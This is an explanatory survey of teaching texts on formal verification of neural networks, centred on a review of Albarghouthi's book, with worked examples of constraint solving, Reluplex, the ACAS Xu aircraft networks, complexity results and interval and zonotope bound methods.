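# Teaching Texts on the Formal Verification of Neural Networks

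## What it means to verify a neural network

Formally verifying a neural network means proving that its output has a stated property for every input in a stated set. The set might contain every image that differs from one photograph by a barely visible amount. The field grew out of program verification, an older branch of computer science that proves software correct. Vehicle's *Introduction*, the first chapter of an online tutorial, cites a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella as one of the earliest attempts. Interest grew after 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues drew attention to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered very slightly to change a network's answer. In 2017, two conference papers applied logic solvers to the problem. Well over a hundred verifiers (programs that attempt such proofs) now exist, along with a common format for stating properties and a yearly competition.

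### The network as a function

A trained network is a fixed function from one list of numbers to another, computed in layers. Each layer starts with an affine step, in which each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. A neuron with two inputs computes z = a1·x1 + a2·x2 + b. The layer then applies an activation function to each z. The most important one here is ReLU, max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

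Bollig's *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) defines a layer as a triple of weight matrix, bias vector and activation function, and a network as a sequence of layers with compatible dimensions. In a ReLU network, every activation is either ReLU or the identity, which leaves its input unchanged and is usually used in the last layer. Without the ReLUs there would be little to verify, because the layers would reduce to a single affine map. ReLU's kink at zero prevents this reduction and makes verification difficult.

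Seen this way, a network is a program without loops. The University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 8* (2024), from a course on trustworthy machine learning, writes a network with two inputs and two ReLUs as six lines of code. To verify a program with a loop, the programmer usually has to supply an invariant, a condition that stays true on every pass. A network needs no invariant, but it also has no author who knew what each line was for.

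Bollig compares two tiny networks, each with two inputs, three ReLUs and one output. The first computes the larger of its two inputs exactly, using the identity max(x1, x2) = ReLU(x1 − x2) + x2. The second has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13, and nobody could tell at a glance what it computes.

### Testing and proving

Bollig reports that the second network returns 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93), so it seems to approximate the maximum of its two inputs. But for (−3, −2) it returns 0.07, while the maximum is −2. The last layer multiplies three ReLU outputs, none of which can be negative, by three positive weights and then adds 0.07, so the output can never fall below 0.07. This short argument proves the bound for all inputs, which no number of tests could do.

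Larger networks raise the same difficulty. Developers normally check a safety requirement on a finite sample of inputs, but the untested inputs can be very numerous and can include ones that occur often in use (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*). Deliberately searching for failures is better than sampling at random, but Zhang (2021) notes in *Efficient and Provable Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that an attack algorithm, which searches for an adversarial example, can miss one that exists. A successful attack gives an upper bound on how far the safe region around an input extends, and a proof gives a lower bound.

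In *Test-time Integrity (verification)*, Cheng tells students that no attack, even an unforeseen one, can succeed against a verified model. This is true only for the inputs that the proof covers. The proof gives no guarantee against an attacker who changes the image by more than it allows for, or in some other way.

How one states the property therefore matters a great deal. The statement, or specification, consists of a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs. In the notation of Singh and colleagues, φ is the set of inputs that meet the precondition and ψ is the set of acceptable outputs. The verifier must establish that f(φ) ⊆ ψ, meaning that the network f maps every input in φ to an output in ψ. Equivalently, many tools check whether there is a counterexample, an input that satisfies the precondition but whose output violates the postcondition. Isac (2026) states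 the task this way in *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*. If no counterexample exists, the property holds.

We can hardly write down the property a user most wants. Nobody can state in mathematics when a picture shows a dog, and Bollig remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. The usual substitute is local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same answer for every input within a fixed distance of one given input. For a photograph that the network correctly labels "car", the precondition allows each pixel to change by up to 8/255 of the brightness scale, and the postcondition requires "car" to still score higher than every other label.

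Local robustness covers only one photograph and its neighbours, and it does not establish whether the photograph's label is correct. Singh and colleagues mention a classifier that gives every input the same label, which is perfectly robust but useless. Global properties, which do not depend on one chosen input, would be more informative, but they are hard to formulate for images and text because a single pixel, for example, has no clear meaning of its own.

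A verifier can answer "proved," "refuted" (with a counterexample), or "unknown." It is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it proves every true property and refutes every false one. Nobody wants to give up soundness, because without it "proved" would give no more assurance than a passed test. But soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always answered "unknown" would be sound. The Pennsylvania lecture therefore also requires precision, which it describes as being as complete as possible, and the ability to handle large networks.

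These aims conflict. Deciding robustness for ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance, and most leading verifiers give up some completeness for speed. They compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every possible output but may be wider than the true range. If the computed range satisfies the postcondition, so does the true range. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. *Bound Propagation Approaches*, an online guide, describes this outcome as a method reporting "unsafe" for a safe network, but "unknown" would be more accurate.

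### A network small enough to verify by hand

Let x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and let the network compute

- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2,
- h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2),
- y = h1 + h2.

Each ReLU has two modes. When its input is positive, it is active and outputs its input unchanged. When its input is negative, it is inactive and outputs zero. At exactly zero the two modes agree, so we can pick either. Two ReLUs have four combinations of modes, and within each combination y is an affine function of the inputs.

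| Signs | Inputs where this happens | y | Range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x1 ≥ x2 and x1 ≥ −x2 | 2·x1 | 0 to 2 |
| z1 ≥ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x2 ≥ x1 and x2 ≥ −x1 | x1 + x2 | 0 to 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≥ 0 | x2 ≤ x1 and x2 ≤ −x1 | x1 − x2 | 0 to 2 |
| z1 ≤ 0, z2 ≤ 0 | x1 ≤ x2 and x1 ≤ −x2 | 0 | 0 only |

When both ReLUs are active, x2 cancels out and y = 2·x1, where x1 runs from 0 to 1. When only the first is active, y is a sum of two numbers that are each at most 1, and it reaches 2 at the corner (1, 1). When only the second is active, the maximum is also 2, at (1, −1). When neither is active, y is 0. These four cases cover the whole square, so y ranges over exactly [0, 2], and it equals 2 all along the edge where x1 = 1.

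With the square as precondition, three postconditions give a verifier three rather different jobs.

1. Is y ≤ 3? True, with 1 to spare.
2. Is y ≤ 2.5? Also true, but with only 0.5 to spare.
3. Is y ≤ 1.5? False. The input (1, 0) gives z1 = z2 = 1 and so y = 2.

Proving y ≤ 2.5 is harder than proving y ≤ 3 for any method that overestimates the range of y. A verifier that has established only that y lies in [0, 3] can prove y ≤ 3 but must return "unknown" for y ≤ 2.5, although both are true.

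The third can be disproved with a single input that violates it, and testing works well here. About 14 per cent of the square violates y ≤ 1.5, so a handful of random tests will probably find a violation. The claim y ≤ 1.99 is also false, but only about one input in 400 violates it, so 100 random tests would all pass about 78 per cent of the time. This network has only two inputs, so one could still test a fine grid of points over the square, but an image has thousands of inputs, which is too many for a grid.

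Checking four cases was enough because an affine function on a region with straight edges takes its largest value at a corner, and corners are easy to check. The method works for any ReLU network, but each additional ReLU can double the number of cases, so n ReLUs give up to 2^n. A network with 300 ReLUs, tiny by modern standards, can have up to about 2 × 10^90 cases.

A network with n ReLUs may have fewer than 2^n combinations to check. Bollig's exact maximum network has three ReLUs and so eight possible combinations, but two of the ReLUs take x2 and −x2 as their inputs, which cannot both be positive or both be negative, so only four combinations occur over a region with nonzero area. A narrower precondition can also reduce the number. If x1 stays in [0.5, 1] and x2 in [−0.25, 0.25], both ReLUs in the small network above are always active and only one case remains. Zhang therefore sorts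 ReLUs into always active, always inactive and unstable, and splits only the unstable ones into two cases. Isac warns that the search tree can still grow to roughly 2^n, but adds that good pruning often makes the running time reasonable. Verification methods differ largely in how they handle these cases. Some pass them to a constraint solver, and others compute approximate bounds that hold across all of them at once.

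### Texts that teach the subject

The texts range from slide decks to books of about 160 pages, and they differ even more in the background knowledge they require.

- Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, takes 157 pages to cover the basic ideas of formal verification and then adapts them to networks. Because *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* supplies those foundations itself, it is the natural first book for someone who has never studied verification.
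- Singh and colleagues (2025) fill 159 pages with one family of methods, abstract interpretation, and carry it on into training and explanation. They write for practitioners in aerospace, finance and the natural sciences as well as for computer scientists, and include a background chapter. It is still a dense read.
- A 2021 survey by Liu and colleagues, *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, has 161 pages. A talk on the same material, which Carnegie Mellon University's *Webinar "Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" available on YouTube* announces, comes with simple teaching versions of the algorithms. It suits readers who would rather compare methods than learn one.
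- Bollig (2026) offers five chapters of lecture notes, from a master's-level course in Paris, on what verification can and cannot decide in principle. The notes recall the necessary linear algebra and automata theory, but a reader should be at ease with proofs.
- The University of Pennsylvania lecture (2024) has 38 slides and explains program verification from scratch to students who have already met adversarial examples. Its sequel, the University of Pennsylvania's *Lecture 9* (2024), moves on to methods.
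- Zhang (2021) and Cheng (undated, adapted from a 2022 conference tutorial) both teach bound propagation in slides. Readers need to be comfortable with matrices. Zhang concedes that the central algorithm is hard to understand for people outside the field.
- *Bound Propagation Approaches* (undated) is a web page on the same methods, with definitions and proof sketches, for someone choosing or building a tool.
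- Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2023), in *The Vehicle Tutorial*, teach a specification language over several web chapters. The first three need two quick software installations, and the later ones also call for PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and Agda, a proof assistant.
- Isac (2026) introduces the verifier Marabou in 38 slides for a workshop on logic and neural networks. Some Python is enough to follow along.
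- ASE 2025's *Order Leading Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification* (2025) is a conference tutorial with a hands-on session, for researchers and practitioners who work between software engineering and deep learning.
- Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write for control engineers who want to prove that a learned controller is stable and safe, so some control theory helps.
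- George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, present a research framework more than a course. It puts networks, their verification and mathematical proofs about them inside the proof assistant Lean, and it assumes a reader who knows Lean or is willing to learn it.

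## Albarghouthi's book: properties and constraint solving

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* grew out of CS 839, a course at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. The full text is free online, and a journal published it in 2021. Albarghouthi presents it as the first introduction to automated verification for deep learning, written for senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students who may have studied neither subject. Readers from machine learning have probably never encountered a satisfiability solver, and readers from program verification may not know what a ReLU is, so the book starts with the basics. Part I defines networks and the properties they might be expected to have. Part II, chapters 4 to 7, encodes both as logical formulas and then builds a solver for them, one algorithm at a time.

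### Networks as graphs

Albarghouthi's book represents a neural network as a directed acyclic graph (nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop), whereas most texts write each layer as a matrix multiplication. Each node outputs one real number, and every node except the inputs computes its output by applying a function to the numbers arriving along its incoming arrows. The nodes can be computed in any order that puts each one after the nodes feeding it. The example network from the previous section has seven nodes (x1, x2, z1, z2, h1, h2 and y) and eight arrows, and z1 and z2 can be computed in either order.

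Albarghouthi concedes that this view is non-standard but finds that it makes the later methods easier to explain. A verification method then needs only a rule for each kind of node and a way to connect nodes, applied repeatedly across the network. The drawback is that readers who move on to tutorials on bound propagation will find the same networks written in matrix form.

### A language for properties

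Chapter 3 writes every property in one form:

{ precondition } r ← f(x) { postcondition }

Here r is the network's output. The notation comes from Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare introduced in 1969 for reasoning about ordinary programs. Robustness to small changes in brightness around an image c looks like this:

{ |x − c| ≤ 0.1 } r1 ← f(x), r2 ← f(c) { class(r1) = class(r2) }

The middle part of a specification can hold several runs, even of different networks, so it can compare one run with another. If f predicts house prices, a larger house should not get a lower price, so the precondition is x > x′ and the postcondition is f(x) ≥ f(x′). Someone replacing a network f with a smaller network g might want the two to agree on every input. The precondition is then "true", which puts no limit on the inputs. This specification will almost certainly fail, because most possible images are noise and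 nobody trained f and g to agree on noise. The book's more practical version requires agreement only on slightly brightened or darkened copies of a finite set of real images.

The best-known example concerns an aircraft that steers away from intruders:

{ d ≥ 55947, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 } r ← f(d, v_own, v_int, …) { the score of "do nothing" is below 1500 }

Here d is the distance to the intruder in feet, and the other two variables are the speeds of the two aircraft. The network scores five possible actions and takes the one with the lowest score, so doing nothing should score low when the intruder is far away and slow. The property requires only that this score be below 1500, so another action could still score lower and be chosen. Writing a good specification here takes knowledge of collision avoidance, and Albarghouthi agrees with those in the field who think that specifying is harder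 than verifying.

### From a network to a formula

To check a property mechanically, the book translates it into linear real arithmetic. Formulas in this logic join linear inequalities, such as x + 3y ≤ 10, with "and", "or" and "not". The translation produces one large formula, the verification condition:

(precondition and network) ⇒ postcondition

The property holds if this formula is true for all values of its variables, or equivalently, if its negation, "precondition and network and not postcondition", has no solution. A solver searches for a solution to the negation, and any it finds is a counterexample.

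For the example network and the claim y ≤ 1.5, the negated formula consists of these constraints, all of which must hold together:

- −1 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and −1 ≤ x2 ≤ 1 (the precondition)
- z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2
- if z1 > 0 then h1 = z1, and if z1 ≤ 0 then h1 = 0
- if z2 > 0 then h2 = z2, and if z2 ≤ 0 then h2 = 0
- y = h1 + h2
- y > 1.5 (the negated postcondition)

Everything here is linear except the two lines about ReLUs. In logic, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so each ReLU adds disjunctions ("or" statements) to a formula that would otherwise be a list of linear constraints. The book attributes nearly all the difficulty of the subject to these disjunctions. Without them, a solver could decide the formula in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

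The formula grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, and for ReLU networks it is exact. The book calls an encoding sound if it includes every behaviour of the network, and complete if it adds no others. A smooth activation such as the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), cannot be expressed in linear arithmetic, so chapter 5 encloses its curve in boxes. For any input between 0 and 1, for example, the formula allows any output between 0.5 and 0.73. This encoding is sound but not complete. A proof is therefore still valid, but a counterexample may use an output that the sigmoid does not give for that input.

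### DPLL: deduction and guessing

Chapter 6 starts with formulas that contain only true-or-false variables. The DPLL algorithm (Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland) takes such a formula as a list of clauses, all of which must hold. Each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. Other formulas must first be converted to this form. Multiplying a formula out can make it exponentially longer, so the book teaches Tseitin's transformation, which gives each subformula a new variable, much as a compiler stores intermediate results in temporary variables. The result's length stays proportional to the original's.

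DPLL alternates between deduction and search. If a clause has only one member, that member has to be true, so the algorithm fills it in and simplifies the other clauses. When no such clause is left, it picks a variable, tries "true", and comes back to try "false" if that leads nowhere. One of the book's examples is

(p or r) and (not p or q) and (not q or not r)

No clause has a single member, so DPLL guesses that p is true. The first clause now holds, and the second shrinks to q, so q must be true. The third then shrinks to "not r", so r is false, and the formula has a solution after one guess. In the worst case, the algorithm tries every combination of truth values.

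### Adding arithmetic

DPLL cannot handle inequalities, so DPLL modulo theories replaces each one with a true-or-false variable and runs DPLL on the result. This step loses information. If p stands for x ≤ 0 and q for x ≥ 10, for example, DPLL can set both to true. A second program, the theory solver, therefore checks whether the inequalities DPLL has chosen can hold together. If they cannot, the algorithm adds a clause forbidding that combination and runs DPLL again. The theory solver only has to handle lists of linear constraints, because DPLL deals with the "or"s.

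To check the claim y ≤ 1.5 on the example network, the solver looks for an input with y > 1.5. DPLL first sets the bounds, the three equations and y > 1.5 to true, since they must all hold, which leaves only the ReLU clauses. Suppose it guesses z1 > 0, which forces h1 = z1, and then z2 > 0, which forces h2 = z2. The theory solver then has a linear problem in which y = z1 + z2 = 2·x1. A solution needs x1 > 0.75 and x2 strictly between −x1 and x1. The input (1, 0) qualifies, with y = 2, so the solver has shown that the claim is false after trying one of the four possible combinations of ReLU cases.

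For the true claim y ≤ 2.5, the last constraint becomes y > 2.5, and the search must check all four combinations. Since y is at most 2 in each of them, the theory solver rejects them all, and each rejection adds a clause that rules out one combination. After the fourth, DPLL has no combinations left to try and reports that the formula has no solution, which proves the property.

### Simplex

A reader can settle the four cases by eye on a network this small. Chapter 7 gives a mechanical method, the simplex algorithm, which George Dantzig developed in 1947 to find the best solution to a set of linear constraints. Verification only requires checking whether any solution exists, so the book leaves out the part of the algorithm that searches for the best one.

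The algorithm first splits each inequality into an equation and a bound. For −2x + y ≥ 2 it introduces a new variable s2 = −2x + y and requires s2 ≥ 2. Every variable starts at zero, which satisfies the equations but perhaps not the bounds. The algorithm then repeats one step:

1. Find a variable on the left side of an equation that is outside its bounds.
2. On the right side of that equation, find a variable with room to move in the direction that helps, and move it just far enough.
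3. Rewrite the equations so that the two variables change sides. This is the pivot.

If no variable on the right can move in the needed direction within its bounds, the constraints contradict one another. The algorithm always takes the first suitable variable in a fixed order (Bland's rule), which prevents it from looping forever.

Albarghouthi compares the simplex algorithm to Whac-A-Mole and illustrates it with three inequalities: x + y ≥ 0, −2x + y ≥ 2 and −10x + y ≥ −5. At (0, 0), only the second fails. Lowering x to −1 satisfies it but violates the first. Raising y to 2/3 and x to −2/3 keeps −2x + y at exactly 2 and satisfies all three.

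The example network can also show how simplex finds a contradiction. When both ReLUs are active, the network has the equation y = 2·x1, with x1 ≤ 1. The book's version of simplex accepts only "at least" and "at most" constraints, so let the constraint be y ≥ 2.5. At the start y is 0, which is too small, so the algorithm raises x1 to 1.25 and pivots, rewriting the equation as x1 = y/2. Now x1 is too large, but lowering it would mean lowering y, which is already at its lower bound of 2.5. This case therefore has no solution.

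### Reluplex

On a network with n ReLUs, DPLL modulo theories may have to call simplex 2^n times. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends simplex to handle ReLUs directly and delay splitting them into cases. The algorithm represents each ReLU as a pair of variables, its input and its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation, just as simplex lets variables temporarily violate their bounds. The verifier Marabou is its successor.

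In the book's version, Reluplex first ignores the ReLUs and runs simplex on the other constraints. If those have no solution, neither does the full problem. Otherwise the algorithm looks for a ReLU whose output does not match its input, changes one of the two to fit the other, and runs simplex again to repair any bounds that this broke. Such repairs could go on forever, so once the algorithm has tried to repair the same ReLU more than a set number of times, it splits that ReLU into its active and inactive cases and solves each separately.

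The book never shows a run of Reluplex, but the example network is small enough for one. The query should be slightly stricter than y ≥ 1.5, since simplex likes to stop exactly on a bound and y = 1.5 would violate nothing. With y ≥ 2:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | y | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 2 |
| Simplex raises h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | h1 does not match z1 |
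| ReLU repair sets z1 to 2 by raising x1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | x1 is above 1, and h2 does not match z2 |
| Simplex lowers x1 and raises x2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | nothing |

The run ends at (1, 1), another counterexample to y ≤ 1.5, without any splits. Simplex happened to satisfy the second ReLU constraint when it repaired x1.

Repairs alone cannot settle whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible. The inputs of the two ReLUs add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2, while their outputs would have to add up to at least 2.5, so every repair breaks something else. When the repair counter reaches its limit, the algorithm splits a ReLU into its active and inactive cases. If it splits h1 first, the inactive case gives y = h2, which is at most 2 because its input x1 − x2 is at most 2. A solver that tracks such bounds can rule this case out immediately. Only the active case needs a second split, so there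 are three cases instead of four. Tracking bounds saves much more on larger networks, where Katz and colleagues often found that splitting about 10 per cent of the ReLUs eliminated the rest.

### The aircraft networks

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers had stored the system's advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, and then replaced the table with 45 networks that together take less than 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs across six hidden layers. Earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes.

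They first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight easy queries, with a limit of four hours per query. Of the SMT solvers (the kind of program chapter 6 describes), CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. The optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds. All eight queries had solutions, so the comparison measures how fast a tool finds a solution, not how fast it proves that none exists.

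The harder test involved ten safety properties.

| Property | Networks | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and slow: "clear of conflict" scores below a threshold | 45 | proved on 41, 4 ran out of time | about 110 hours in total |
| Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring option | 36 | proved on 1, refuted on 35 | about 23 hours in total |
| Intruder directly ahead: never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | 42 each | proved on all | about 8 and 3.5 hours in total |
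| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | ran out of time | – |

On the 41 networks where the first property held, Reluplex made about 1.5 million case splits, or about 37,000 per network, a tiny fraction of the 2^300 possible cases. Proving one property of one network still took nearly three hours on average, and another property in the set took 50 hours.

The solver's 35 refutations were correct, but the specification was wrong. The developers examined the refutations and decided that the networks were behaving acceptably. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so if that advice was to turn, they may keep giving it even when the intruder is far away.

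### How hard the problem is

Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. More precisely, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether some input that meets given conditions produces an output that meets given conditions. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, and a problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP translates into it.

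The input itself can serve as the certificate, but because inputs are real numbers, this requires a proof that a suitable one exists with few enough digits. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) found flaws in the original proofs, though it did not dispute the result, and proposed a simpler certificate, a list of the active ReLUs. Once that list is fixed, only linear constraints remain. An expanded version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), extended the argument to every piecewise linear activation function.

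For the other direction, one can turn a logic puzzle into a network. An example is 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses with three members each. The network has one input x between 0 and 1 for each variable. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero makes x behave like false or true. For a clause such as (a or not b or c), with s = a + (1 − b) + c, the expression 1 − ReLU(1 − s) equals 1 if at least one member is true and 0 if none is. If every clause's expression is also required to equal 1, a suitable input exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. The network needs one layer of ReLUs, which agrees with the 2021 paper's finding that even single-layer networks are hard to verify.

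A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle. NP-completeness doesn't determine how long a particular network takes to verify, and hard problems of this sort can be quite manageable in practice. A chart in the University of Pennsylvania lecture shows solvers for Boolean formulas handling about 10 variables in 1960 and 10,000 by 2001. NP-completeness also doesn't imply that exponential time is unavoidable, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ.

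For a long time many researchers assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. Under this hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted it with an AI-generated proof. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the new running time as roughly 2 to the power n·log log n/√(log n), up to a constant in the exponent. The exponent now grows slightly more slowly than n. P versus NP remains open.

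For verifiers this changes very little. The construction above translates 3-SAT into networks, but a faster 3-SAT algorithm would help verifiers only if networks could be translated into 3-SAT without adding many variables. Fortnow points out that such translations already fail for the travelling salesman problem because they add too many variables. A translation from networks would probably fail too, since it would need Boolean variables for the digits of every number in the network's arithmetic. The new algorithm is also no use on real inputs, because Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

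Under the hypothesis, the 3-SAT construction implied that verification takes exponential time in the number of ReLUs, at least on the worst networks. That argument no longer holds. Its conclusion may still be true, but it needs other support. The book's own claim, that the problem is NP-hard, is unaffected.

### How well the book teaches it

Parts I and II are strongest where the reader can work through the material by hand. DPLL, DPLL modulo theories and simplex each have a small worked example, and simplex has a second one that ends in a contradiction. The tone is also friendlier to beginners than that of most logic texts, with an apology for the superscripts and jokes about them.

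Few worked examples connect one chapter to the next. The largest network that chapter 5 encodes has one ReLU, and the only complete query it follows to a counterexample concerns the function f(x) = x. Chapter 7 translates a small problem into the form Reluplex needs but doesn't solve it, although the original paper includes a worked run that a teacher could use. A student can therefore finish Part II without seeing a network verified from start to finish. These chapters also have no exercises.

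The book has a few slips. The general formula for the pivot has its signs reversed, though the example that follows it has them right. In the same example, the final value of s3 should be 22/3, not 7/3. The monotonicity property compares r′ with itself.

Rounding is a more serious problem. Exact fractions are slow, so Reluplex computes in ordinary floating-point numbers and corrects its tableau (its table of equations) when the error grows too large. Albarghouthi writes that this ensures sound results, but Katz and colleagues, who created Reluplex, wrote that it does not guarantee soundness and left that for future work. Separately, the formula uses real numbers while the running network uses machine numbers. Albarghouthi does warn readers about this, citing Jia and Rinard's result that a network verified over the reals may not be robust at the level of bits. The Pennsylvania lecture illustrates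 the general point with a program that averages two 32-bit integers by adding them and halving the sum, which gives the wrong average when the sum overflows.

The book also omits conflict-driven clause learning, apart from a mention at the end of chapter 6. Real solvers use it to work out which earlier guesses caused a contradiction, so they can undo several at once. In the paper's example, a solver that has made eight nested splits may find that the fifth caused the contradiction and drop the last three immediately. Without this idea, a reader will probably underestimate how well these solvers perform.

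Most of Part II has aged slowly, since DPLL and simplex were already decades old in 2021. Reluplex is no longer the leading method. In 2024 the Pennsylvania lecture named alpha-beta-CROWN, which relies on bound propagation, as the winner of the yearly competition. But *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for the convolutional networks common in image recognition, still builds on Reluplex.

Teachers also still use the book. Mitra uses it as the reference for the Reluplex slides in *Verifying Neural Networks*, and students in a University of Virginia seminar read it before turning to research papers. The University of Illinois' *Advanced Topics in Programming Systems* (2023) includes it in its resource list. *Constrained-Based Verification* (2025) is a set of notes on Part II by a member of a UCLA group whose advisor had assigned the reading. The book has been translated into Korean as *신경망검증소개*.

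## Albarghouthi's book: computing with sets of inputs

Part II of *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* covers constraint-based methods, which search for one input that breaks the property. The methods in Part III run the network on all the allowed inputs at once and check the outputs. Part III does not build on Part II, so a reader can go there straight from Part I. The main reason to learn its methods is that they can handle larger networks. When Albarghouthi wrote the book in 2021, constraint-based methods had reached networks of about a hundred thousand ReLUs, while the methods in Part III had reached a million neurons in more than thirty layers. However, these methods can fail to prove a property that is true.

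The book uses abstract interpretation, a framework that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 for ordinary programs. The general theory uses lattices, a kind of ordered set. The book leaves them out because it only analyses networks, and the reader needs little more than inequalities and some plane geometry.

### One run for infinitely many inputs

Chapter 8 extends a network f from single inputs to sets of inputs:

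fˢ(X) = { f(x) : x in X }

X might be the set of images whose pixels each differ by at most 0.1 from a given image with label 1. The network f is robust around that image if every output in fˢ(X), the set of f's outputs on X, gives label 1 the highest score. The book calls fˢ the set semantics of f. A computer can't evaluate fˢ(X) one input at a time, because X is infinite, and even the images that fit a computer's number format are too many to try.

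The solution is to allow only sets with a short description, such as "all numbers from 2 to 5". A family of such sets is called an abstract domain. For each operation in the network, one then writes an abstract transformer fᵃ, a rule that takes a set in the domain and returns a set in the domain. For f(x) = x + 1 on intervals, the rule is fᵃ([l, u]) = [l + 1, u + 1], so adding one to the two endpoints accounts for every number in the interval.

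A transformer is sound if its result contains everything the operation can output, so that fˢ(S) ⊆ fᵃ(S) for every shape S. The proof can be very short. For example, the transformer for addition adds the lower ends of two intervals and adds their upper ends. It is sound because if l ≤ x ≤ u and l′ ≤ y ≤ u′, then l + l′ ≤ x + y ≤ u + u′. Chaining sound transformers gives another sound transformer, so proving soundness once for each kind of node covers every network made of such nodes.

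The result may also contain values that the network never outputs. If one of these values violates the postcondition, the verifier must return "unknown" even when the property holds. The method is therefore incomplete, though still sound.

### Intervals

The simplest domain gives each quantity a lower and an upper bound. Several quantities together form a box. The rules for a network are:

- Affine step, c1·x1 + … + cn·xn: for each term take the smaller and the larger of ci·li and ci·ui, then add up the smaller ones and the larger ones. A negative coefficient swaps the two ends.
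- ReLU: [l, u] becomes [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)]. The same rule works for any function that never decreases, such as the sigmoid.

On the example network, with x1 and x2 in [−1, 1], the affine step gives z1 and z2 in [−2, 2]. The ReLUs turn these into h1 and h2 in [0, 2], and the last addition gives y in [0, 4]. The true range is [0, 2], but the interval upper bound of 4 is too loose to prove y ≤ 2.5, or even y ≤ 3.

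Every bound before the last addition is exact. For example, z1 and h1 can both reach 2. But z1 = 2 requires the input (1, 1) and z2 = 2 requires (1, −1), so y = 4 would need x2 to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The addition rule uses only the two intervals, which don't record that both came from the same input.

In interval arithmetic this is called the dependency problem, and the book calls the interval domain "non-relational". Its example is a tiny network that computes x + (−x). The output is always 0, but for x in [0, 1] the interval rules give [0, 1] + [−1, 0] = [−1, 1]. The network contains no ReLU, so a better treatment of ReLU would not help.

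Cutting the input into pieces tightens the bound. If x2 ranges over an interval of width w, the upper bounds of z1 and z2 add up to 2 + w, so y ≤ 2 + w. Two pieces of width 1 give y ≤ 3, and four of width 0.5 give y ≤ 2.5. With thousands of inputs, the number of pieces becomes enormous, so practical tools choose carefully where to cut. The book refers to work that combines bounds with search but does not cover it.

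Computing with intervals also takes only about twice the work of running the network once, and graphics processors handle it well. The intervals help constraint solvers too, because a solver can replace a ReLU with a linear function if the ReLU's input interval lies entirely above or below zero, which leaves one fewer "or" to deal with.

### Zonotopes

Chapter 9 keeps track of where each quantity came from. It writes every quantity as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, called generators, each of which ranges over [−1, 1]:

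c0 + c1·ε1 + … + cm·εm

Several such expressions together describe a set of points called a zonotope. In the plane, (1 + ε1, 2 + ε2) is a square, (2 + ε1, 2 + ε1) is a line segment because both coordinates move together, and (2 + ε1, 3 + ε1 + ε2) is a slanted parallelogram. The lowest value of an expression is its centre minus the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, and the highest is its centre plus that sum.

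Affine steps lose no precision, because the abstract transformer applies them directly to the coefficients. For the x + (−x) network, the analysis now gives exactly 0 because the terms cancel.

ReLU needs three cases. If l ≥ 0, the expression passes through unchanged, and if u ≤ 0, the result is 0. If the ReLU is unstable, meaning that its input z can have either sign, the book encloses the bent curve between two parallel lines, λz below and λz + u(1 − λ) above. The steeper the lines, the closer together they are, but the upper one must still clear zero at z = l, and this limits the slope to λ = u/(u − l). The output becomes

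λ·z + η + η·ε_new, with η = u(1 − λ)/2

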